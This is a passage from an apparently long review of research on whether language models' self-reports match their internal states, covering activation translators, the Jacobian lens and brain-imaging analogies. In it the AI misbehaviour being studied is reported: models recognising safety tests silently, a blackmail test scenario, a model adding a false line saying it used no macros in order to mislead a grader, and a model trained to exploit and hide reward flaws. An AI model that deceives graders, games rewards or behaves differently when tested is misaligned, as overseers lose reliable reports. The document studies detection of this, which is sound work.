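The penalty's strength, λ, was 1 in the main tests. The explanations covered three kinds of influence: hints in exam questions, an instruction that frames a story from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and a role given to a user whose request the model might refuse.

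The penalty did not prevent every change in the model's behaviour. When the explanations of the old and new behaviour differed, the model's own explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Across all questions with hints, its explanations matched its new behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. The researchers never gave it an explanation of its new behaviour. Without the penalty, the model's answers changed much more, and its explanations matched the original model better than the new one.

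Another control bears on the objection about shared representations. Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the first trained model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the first model correctly in 78.5% of cases, nearly ten percentage points less often than the first model explained itself. Architecture and starting weights can't account for the gap, because the two models shared both. The first model may again have worked out what it would answer without the hint and reported that. Its explanations would then be based on its current behavior, but they would describe its answers and not the process behind them.

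The researchers also looked for a common cause of the answers and the explanations. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one but not the other. They copied the activation at one layer and token from one question to the other, and measured how far this moved the answer and, in a separate run, the explanation. Across all the positions they tried, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected, because both runs contain the question and copying an early activation can change how the model represents it. The comparison with the model trained without a penalty, which had a correlation of 0.527, is therefore more informative.

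The explanations can also reflect behaviour that the model learns from other training. Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, without giving it explanations of those answers. It still correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model without the nonsense training predicted these answers no better than chance. The explanations also stayed accurate when the researchers mixed in more ordinary material, such as empathetic dialogue that makes models agree with users more readily.

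It is less clear when this works. In one experiment, the researchers kept updating the explanations during training so that a fixed share of them matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched, but not at 60%. Yet it also appeared when they trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agreed with those for Qwen in only 53% of cases. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still described Qwen's current behaviour better than that of either original model. Llama's explanations may do less harm than random errors because they follow a pattern of their own. Guo and colleagues call their account incomplete, and they also found evidence against it when they varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

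### Testing for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues tested more directly whether the same part of the model produces both a decision and the report about it. Their Qwen3-32B learned to make decisions before it could report on them accurately, so they could compare an early version whose reports were unfaithful with a later one whose reports were faithful.

The training had left the original weights unchanged and stored everything the model learned in an adapter, a small set of additional weights in every layer. The researchers removed the adapter one layer at a time to see when the choices and reports changed. In the faithful version, both changed five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one. Perhaps a model can report a preference only if that preference is stored early enough to be used by the layers that put things into words.

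An experiment with the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this idea. The model did not report faithfully when the researchers trained all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more faithful, but training only the later layers did not. The improvement therefore depended on which layers were trained, not just on training fewer weights.

To test for a shared cause, the researchers chose new characters and trained two small adapters for each, one on top of the early version and one on top of the late. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version reported faithfully. They then estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. If the same parts matter for both, the two lists of scores will be similar. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful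 ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both the faithful and unfaithful models. For choosing, layer 38 mattered most in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and having the model do the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

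This is good evidence against causal bypassing as a full explanation of the faithful reports. If training had taught the models to choose and to report separately, different parts of the adapter should matter for each. But every faithful model was built on the late version and every unfaithful one on the early version, so the difference in similarity may partly reflect something else that changed during training. Across 100 characters within the early version alone, similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.197, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

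The scores of the faithful and unfaithful models also overlap, so a low score can't show that a particular report is ungrounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the faithful models with low scores may be correct confabulators, which give accurate reports through a mechanism unconnected to their choices. A test of grounding should be able to distinguish correct confabulators from other faithful models, but nobody has independently confirmed that these low-scoring models are confabulators.

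### An existing ability or a new detector

Tests on new examples show that trained models do more than repeat memorised reports. Plunkett and colleagues tested their models on new characters, and Li and colleagues tested theirs on new features. After training only on features, Llama 3.1 8B could also describe whole activations, but it scored 49.7 on these, not much more than the 43.3 it scored without training. These tests still used the same kind of report as the training. None of these studies tested, for example, whether a model trained to state its preferences could report how it had added two numbers. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only reports about choices between options with several attributes.

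Training may also create the ability it seems to reveal, because enough labelled examples can build something like a probe into the model. Singh and colleagues therefore left out models that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect changes to their activations. Ferrara's trained version of Qwen may have a detector that the ordinary version lacks. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned, which also raises the question of whether the training created the ability to report them.

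Some evidence suggests that the ability existed before training. GPT-4o reported its new preferences fairly well before it had been shown any correct reports, and Atkinson and colleagues never showed their models any. Adding a single vector also made Gemma much better at detecting injected concepts, and that is a very small change from which to build a detector. The evidence is weaker for Guo and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, which explained its behaviour correctly only 14% to 18% of the time before training, even with worked examples in the prompt.

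A new detector could still be useful to someone supervising a model. It would need to track the model's current state, as the explanations of hints did when the model's behaviour changed. It would also need testing on each new kind of report, because a model that can predict the effect of a hint may not be able to describe a calculation.

Errors in the labels used for training also limit this approach. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that their judge had given the lowest score, and found that only about 27 were clear mistakes by the explaining model. Inaccurate or vague feature labels were a more common cause of the low scores. A model trained on such labels can learn their errors too. Later agreement between its reports and the method that produced the labels is weak evidence that either is right, because the model learned to report from that method.

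## Translating activations into words and comparing them with what the model says

Researchers can judge a description of an activation without labelled examples, for example by giving the description to a second model and seeing how well that model can rebuild the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build translators for several Claude models, then compared the translations with what Claude Opus 4.6 had written.

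### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a new vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

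loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the vector the reconstructor makes from z. The reconstructor learns to predict h from z. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. Training makes a description more likely if it led to a small loss.

To report how well this works, the researchers compare the loss with the natural variation among activations:

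variance explained = 1 − loss / variance of the activations

Always producing the average activation would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The autoencoders for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus texts that broke off at random points and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, so its style and its initial descriptions of activations came from the guesses of a model that had seen only the text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

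### Why a false description can rebuild an activation well

The two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the variance explained went up. To check the later autoencoders for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered descriptions, so it was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

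But a description can help the reconstructor because of its meaning and still be false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer claimed that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it did not. The reconstructor can still use the name to infer that the activation relates to Korean history, which is roughly right. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, reconstruction worsened most for true claims, less for false claims related to the text, and least for unrelated false claims. These differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is a weak check on whether any one claim is true.

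According to The Decoder's news report *AI safety tests have a new problem*, general themes in the descriptions were accurate about 64% of the time, and specific details such as quotes and numbers were accurate 24% of the time. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the rebuilding improved.

A description may also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, could use descriptions to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes still classified the same activations better than was possible from the descriptions. Horikawa's test of picking the right video out of 100 has the same limitation.

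A claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a baking recipe that the verbalizer describes as a text about dogs. The description is probably wrong about the computation, but the researchers don't call it false because they can't rule out that the model represented dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and they give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

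### Tests that Claude seemed to recognise

A model may behave well in a safety test because it suspects it is being tested. Reading its reasoning won't reveal this if the model never mentions its suspicion. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In a published example, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but one translation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

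To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses in each transcript into descriptions. A grading model judged whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one description did. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. A second grader looked for mentions of a test in what Claude had written.

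The researchers used 16 sets of tests, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. On 10 of them, the translations indicated test recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. Claude mentioned a test in writing in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. The translations also indicated test recognition in 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

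The comparison with ordinary use is essential because one description is enough to flag a transcript. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged as showing awareness.

The method can also miss cases where Claude recognizes a test. On the blackmail test, the translations indicated recognition less often than Claude's own text did. The randomly chosen tokens mostly fell outside the short passages where Claude wrote about a test, and even the translations of tokens next to those passages didn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how often Claude believes it is in a test.

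They also made changes that should affect how likely Claude was to suspect a test. Making the prompts more realistic reduced the measured recognition of being tested or left it unchanged on all 11 tests they rewrote, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measured recognition on all six tests they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. This happened even on exam questions where Claude wrote nothing about a test.

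The rewritten prompts are weak evidence because the verbalizer could infer the text from the activation and recognise the test on its own. It started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and knows the same benchmarks. One description that was counted as showing awareness of being tested called the input a "GPQA-style question", which may only describe its format. Adding the vector gives better evidence because the prompt stays the same, though Claude's response may change. The measurement seems to track something in the activations related to being tested, but a simple probe might track it equally well.

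Nobody had asked Claude in these transcripts whether it suspected a test, so the results suggest that its written reasoning left something out, not that it gave a false report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for not simply asking afterwards. The question might lead Claude to a conclusion it had not reached before, and Claude might not answer honestly.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it had used none. Translations of its activations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about being graded. Anyone who reads the program can see that the line is false, but the evidence for the motive comes only from the translations.

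A translation is more convincing when a second method supports it. Opus 4.6 once used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem. Words related to deception appeared in the translations only at the answer, so the researchers think Opus noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

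### How a translator invents reasoning

Other translators, which Karvonen and colleagues call activation oracles, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Researchers train them on questions whose answers they know from the original text, for example because it includes an earlier instruction to discuss a particular topic. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles do better if they first learn to reconstruct the surrounding text from activations.

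An oracle that can reconstruct the text may also be able to guess the answer from it, and the question makes guessing easier by indicating what kind of answer would fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple changes of wording raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle why Claude had given a certain answer about electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names.

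In a 2026 test, researchers had open models answer about 900 school competition problems immediately, without written working, and then looked for the silent reasoning in translations of the models' activations. When an oracle for Qwen3-8B received the activations from the text of a problem, it wrote fluent solutions that led to the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. Those solutions can't describe how Qwen reached its wrong answers. The oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself.

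The oracle also invented reasoning when it didn't receive the activations from the problem text. In one example, Qwen correctly answered 16 to a problem about how many teams of at most eight could be formed from 128 students, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight to get 4.

The same researchers tested natural language autoencoders for other open models. Gemma 3 27B got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right and 78 wrong. Before the right answers, 76% of the descriptions contained at least a hint of reasoning that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of thought. Before the wrong answers, only 14% contained even a hint. The verbalizer may make up steps from what it can recover of the problem and the answer, which is easier when the answer is right. Or Gemma may have guessed on many of the problems it got wrong, which would leave no reasoning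 to describe.

A low reconstruction loss is little reason to trust the numbers in a description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten imitations let the reconstructor rebuild an activation about as well as a real description did. The autoencoders also reconstructed small differences poorly. On variants of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, all three had a larger error than always predicting the average activation would give.

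Editing a description provides a causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations, rebuilt an activation from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The result supports the descriptions, although the original behaviour depended heavily on details of the prompt and did not reappear through Anthropic's public interface.

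The mathematics researchers used a harder control, which was to test edits taken from a different problem. They removed apparent mistakes from Gemma's descriptions and used the edits in the same way, which corrected its answer on 11 of 65 problems. Edits from a different problem corrected 10. Many of the corrections therefore had nothing to do with the particular mistake, and a comparison with random vectors alone could fail to show this.

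### Information that is not in the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on most of their evaluations. Translations that only repeat the text are no more useful than the text itself. Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to the neurofeedback experiments. A better test uses information that is in the model but not in the text.

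*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a verbalizer trained only on a model's original version to translate activations from three altered versions, each trained to conceal a different word. The text was the same for all three, but the translations gave three different answers, which reconstructing the text can't explain. The verbalizer also could not have learned the secret words beforehand, because it was trained only on the original model.

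Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a larger test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. According to The Decoder, an AI agent with access to translations found the cause of the model's behavior in 12% of its investigations, while agents that used conversation or sparse features (learned by a sparse autoencoder) instead almost never did. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have contributed its own knowledge of the flaws instead of reading it from the activations.

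In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also found that translating a model's activations before it wrote anything could reveal what it had been trained to do. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's message. Such results show that translations can sometimes reveal information that isn't in the text. But a trained habit or a secret word is a lasting property of a model, and describing how the model solved one particular problem requires more than detecting such a property.

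Researchers can also ask a model for the same information directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which translations should reveal facts about a writer, such as age group or native language. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings to check whether the model could simply state it. Comparing its answers with the translations shows what the translations add to what the model would report anyway.

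### How the Jacobian lens finds words a model could say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation into a ranked list of single words that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later in the text. It does this without a second language model, which could invent things. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

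To build it, the researchers measure how a very small change in the residual stream at one layer and token changes the final vector there and at later tokens. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over many tokens in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later token) / ∂(vector at this layer and token)

They then multiply an activation by J and use the model's last step to convert the result into word scores. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used that last step without J when they looked for a hidden "yes" in Qwen. Leaving out J works well near the end of a model, but J corrects for changes in how the model represents words from layer to layer.

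Averaging across texts separates what a model could say from what it is about to say in one text. In a question about the number of legs on a spider, the activation for "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't make "8" more likely, but it may still make the word "spider" more likely, and the average keeps this more common effect.

Each word has its own direction at each layer, and only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can express. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

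### Spiders, ants and silent arithmetic

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

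Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps made the expected new answer the top-ranked one in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer. The model therefore seems to have used the animal to find the number. The timing is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction worked only because it already contained some of the number 6.

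In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. When Sonnet was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens first showed words such as "arithmetic", then "nine", and at later layers "seven". In the last few layers it showed the next piece of "crookedly". Without an instruction to do the arithmetic, the target words almost never appeared. A reader could not have known from the copied text whether Sonnet had done the calculation.

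Lindsey had already found that an instruction to think about aquariums leaves a trace in a model's activations while it copies a sentence. The new finding is that intermediate results leave a trace too, even though the prompt doesn't mention them. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

But the lens shows the results of these steps, not how the model did each one. It could show 21 without revealing whether Opus carried a digit or combined a rough total with a last digit. So a model that could report everything in its J-space might still be unable to explain how it adds.

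### Which contents the model can report

The lens finds directions that affect words, so we should expect them to have some connection with reports. To test whether these directions are special, Gurnee and colleagues also measured concepts without the lens, by averaging activations. They split each measured concept into its J-space component and the rest, and swapped each part separately. Sonnet's report task was to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. The reasoning task used questions like the one about the spider.

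| Part swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer first in the reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept in the report task, and 10% to 15% in the reasoning task. A concept can therefore be easy to read from the activations with a probe even though the model uses only a small part of its representation to name it. This could be one reason probes often succeed where self-reports fail.

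In another test of injected thoughts, the researchers started Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected one. Claude most often named "elephant", much as Qwen had favoured "apple", and "elephant" already appeared in the lens while Claude was reading the question. When the researchers injected the direction for "lightning" during the question, Claude named lightning at the right point in its answer and not before. Switching off a small group of attention heads that pass J-space contents to later tokens reduced such reports from 54% to 9%. Claude can therefore name a concept from an earlier state without continued injection while it answers. But because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment tests only the naming.

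Some processing doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When asked to name the language, Sonnet answered "French", and its answer to a request for a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it, so it was still using information about the language that contradicted its answers.

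A question can also bring information into the J-space. When Sonnet continued a passage, it could break lines at roughly the right width while no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines. A correct answer about line length therefore doesn't show that the model was using the reported number before anyone asked. Martorell and Bianchi found a similar problem when their question about mood changed the state they wanted to measure.

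Some J-space contents never appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, and wrote the start of its answer for it, selecting its less-preferred option. Although "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, Sonnet went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, and its argument showed no sign of the conflict.

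The lens can also be used to check whether recognising a safety test changes a model's behaviour. In a version of the blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet's activations. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 responses. Recognising the test therefore contributed to the good behaviour, although Sonnet still declined to blackmail in most cases. Sonnet had usually mentioned the test before the intervention, unlike Opus 4.6 in the silent cases.

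Removing the strongest J-space contents also made Claude describe its own experience in more detached, mechanical language. It had the same effect when Claude described how another person feels while opening an unexpected letter. The J-space therefore contributes to writing about experience in general, so this result is not evidence that Claude's descriptions of its own experience come from observing itself.

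### What the lens misses and what commentators replied

The model may represent a thought that doesn't appear in the lens. The lens detects single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several words to name, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, perhaps because Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or in directions the lens doesn't capture. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the J-space.

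They compare the J-space with the "global workspace", the theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. Their claim is about these functions, and they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They note that a brain's workspace sends information back through repeated loops, while a language model passes it forward through its layers. They also did not find the separate specialised processors that the theory describes.

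Anthropic invited responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is based on several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey. Anthropic was still revising its paper at the time, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

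## Where the brain-scan analogy holds and where it fails

Global workspace theory mostly interests specialists, but a simpler comparison between models and brains has reached a wide audience. Anthropic announced its work on attribution graphs on 27 March 2025. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, described the new tool as "a bit like the fMRI scans" that show which brain regions matter for different kinds of thinking. Perrigo, covering the announcement for Time in *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, compared it to imaging a person's brain to see which parts "light up".

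According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), using a probe is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method for reading brain activity from patterns across many voxels.

Neither reporter spells out an argument about self-reports, but a reader could easily infer one:

1. Scans let researchers link the thoughts people report to activity in particular brain regions.
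2. Activations are to a language model what brain activity is to a person.
3. Researchers can therefore link activations to what a model says about its thinking, and use them to check it.

### Labels that come from the reports

Labels for both brain activity and a model's activations have to come from another source. In brain imaging, they come from instructions, stimuli and people's reports, which researchers roughly trust. Most volunteers who agree to imagine playing tennis will do it, and someone who hears a beep and reports that they were just talking silently to themselves has no obvious reason to make it up.

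With a language model, researchers want to test the report itself. Suppose they want to know whether a model really is uncertain when it claims to be. They collect 1,000 answers in which it claims to be unsure and 1,000 in which it claims to be sure, and train a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. On new answers, the probe's output matches the model's claims 95% of the time. This doesn't show that the claims are true, because the probe could do just as well if they had nothing to do with uncertainty. The activations produce the words, so something in them must differ between "I'm sure" and "I'm not sure", and the probe can detect that difference.

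Testing the probe on new answers doesn't solve this problem. New data does help against the circular analysis that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in fMRI papers, because noise that happened to look like an effect won't recur. But if the model tends to say it is unsure about medical questions regardless of what it knows, it will do so in the new answers too.

The researchers need a label that doesn't depend on the model's report. For example, they could ask each question 50 times and count how often the answer changes. If they trained the probe on those counts, a disagreement between the probe and the model's claim would be evidence against the claim. Most experiments on self-reports have a label of this kind. Lindsey knew which concept he had injected, and Atkinson and colleagues estimated their model's preferences from its choices.

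Instructions label a model's activations less reliably than they label a person's brain activity. The patient who imagined tennis lay silent in the scanner, so his brain activity could not have come from acting out the instruction in words. Martorell and Bianchi's probe for happiness was built from a model's written answers, so it may detect cheerful writing rather than happiness.

### Directions instead of regions

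Every entry in a language model's residual stream has a value at every token, so nothing in the model corresponds to a dark area of a brain scan lighting up. In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), an interview with an Anthropic researcher, Batson explains that some single neurons are partly interpretable but that combinations of neurons matter more. A colourful map of the brain, by contrast, suggests that each kind of thought has its own place.

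A common hypothesis treats an activation as a sum of directions, each standing for a concept:

activation = a₁ × direction 1 + a₂ × direction 2 + a₃ × direction 3 + …

Most of the strengths (a₁, a₂ and so on) are zero at any one time. This lets a model represent many more concepts than its vectors have entries, but the directions have to overlap. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations this way, with 3,200 directions in vectors of 100 entries and about 20 directions active at a time.

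An activation is ambiguous when the vectors for different concepts overlap. In a model whose activations have only two numbers, "sea" might be (1, 0), "bird" (0, 1) and "gull" (0.7, 0.7). The activation (0.7, 0.7) could then be "gull" at full strength, or "sea" and "bird" at 0.7 each. A method that prefers few active features will report "gull", but the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which reading is correct. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that separate attempts to find features in the same model can produce different ones. The broader subspaces that the features occupy are more stable.

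This objection applies mainly to the popular idea of brain scans. Neuroscientists also read patterns that no single region or neuron carries. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task information from a population of neurons after leaving out the individually selective ones.

A model can also have something like a brain region. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions involved in understanding other people's minds. The method compares responses to material that requires this ability, such as stories about false beliefs, with responses to closely matched material that doesn't, to identify a subnetwork of the model. Layers also provide a rough location, and Lindsey's experiments on injected thoughts and forced words worked best at different layers.

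### Complete access and the Donkey Kong transistor

Perrigo points out that a brain scan gives only a very fuzzy picture of what neurons are doing, while researchers can inspect every step of a model's computation. They can also run the same model again with one thing changed. In Batson's example, a judge who has seen inadmissible evidence can't forget it, but an AI model can decide the case again without it.

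Researchers can make changes inside the model as well. Claude wrote a line of poetry ending in "rabbit", but when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature before it wrote the line, it ended the line with "habit" instead. Batson compares this to what neuroscientists do. The closest equivalent is silencing or stimulating brain tissue, since a scan doesn't change brain activity. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers have used such methods to show that face-selective neurons contribute to recognising faces. Researchers can rarely intervene this way in people, and never as precisely as in a model.

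Batson told Kahn that researchers would soon know more about how models think than about how people think, because "we can just do all the experiments we want". Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether that kind of freedom is enough to understand a system. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this processor works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results of standard neuroscience methods against its known design.

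They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. These 385 transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, that one game needs while starting up and another doesn't. A researcher used to studying animals might mistakenly conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

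Other methods also found structure that had little to do with how the chip works. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over areas of the chip, much as fMRI does with brain tissue, they saw rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. An analysis of all the transistors together did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But finding these signals doesn't explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

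Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain, and the same applies to a complete record of a model's activations. But they deliberately applied neuroscience methods naively to a microprocessor, and they studied only three complicated behaviours. They suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers can give a language model that kind of task, as Ameisen and colleagues did with addition.

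Even when an intervention changes behavior, the reason can remain unclear. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted, but a bird with permanent damage there soon recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden change disturbs other parts of the circuit. In language models, too, later components sometimes compensate for part of the loss after researchers remove an attention head.

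*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates a related problem with two components that each copy an input that is either on or off. The output is on if at least one component is on. Removing either component changes nothing, so someone who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Someone who keeps only one will find that it reproduces the behaviour perfectly and may take it for the whole mechanism. Switching one component on while the input is off shows that it can affect the output. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiment will distinguish between the possible explanations.

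Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe a case in which researchers located factual knowledge in the middle perceptron layers of a GPT model, but where the knowledge was located turned out to be a poor guide to editing it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had misunderstood what those layers do, because they had no step-by-step account of how the model retrieves a fact.

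### A "deception" feature with invented numbers

Reverse inference is as much of a problem for features as it is for brain regions. Suppose researchers have labelled a feature "deception" because it is active when a model deceives its user. It is also active when the model writes a story about a con artist. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Type of response | Responses | Feature active |
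|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | 100 | 90 |
| Fiction about deception | 500 | 400 |
| Everything else | 9,400 | 94 |

The feature is active in 90% of the deceptive responses and only 5% of the others. Its Bayes factor is therefore about 18, compared with 2.3 for Poldrack's cube in Broca's area. But only 90 of the 584 responses in which it is active are deceptive, so when the feature is active, the probability that the model is deceiving the user is about 15%.

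Suppose that after each of these 584 responses, researchers ask the model whether it was deceiving the user, and it always says no. Its answer conflicts with the feature every time but is correct in 494 cases. Anyone who took the feature as the truth would wrongly conclude that the model was lying in those 494 answers.

The probability also depends on where people use the model, even when the feature is the same. On a website for writers, where 5,000 of 10,000 responses might be fiction about deception, the same rates would give about 2%. In a customer service system with no fiction, they would give 48%.

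It is easier to measure how often a feature activates in a language model than how often a region activates in a brain. Poldrack had to estimate his rates from the studies researchers chose to publish, while people with access to a model can check a feature on as many stories and conversations as they like. They can also strengthen a feature labeled "deception" while the model answers an ordinary factual question. If the model then starts telling a story about a con artist, the label is probably wrong.

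The first row of the table is the hardest to fill in because researchers have to identify responses in which the model really was deceiving the user, and they have to do so without relying on either the feature or the model's confession.

### Dead salmons in random networks

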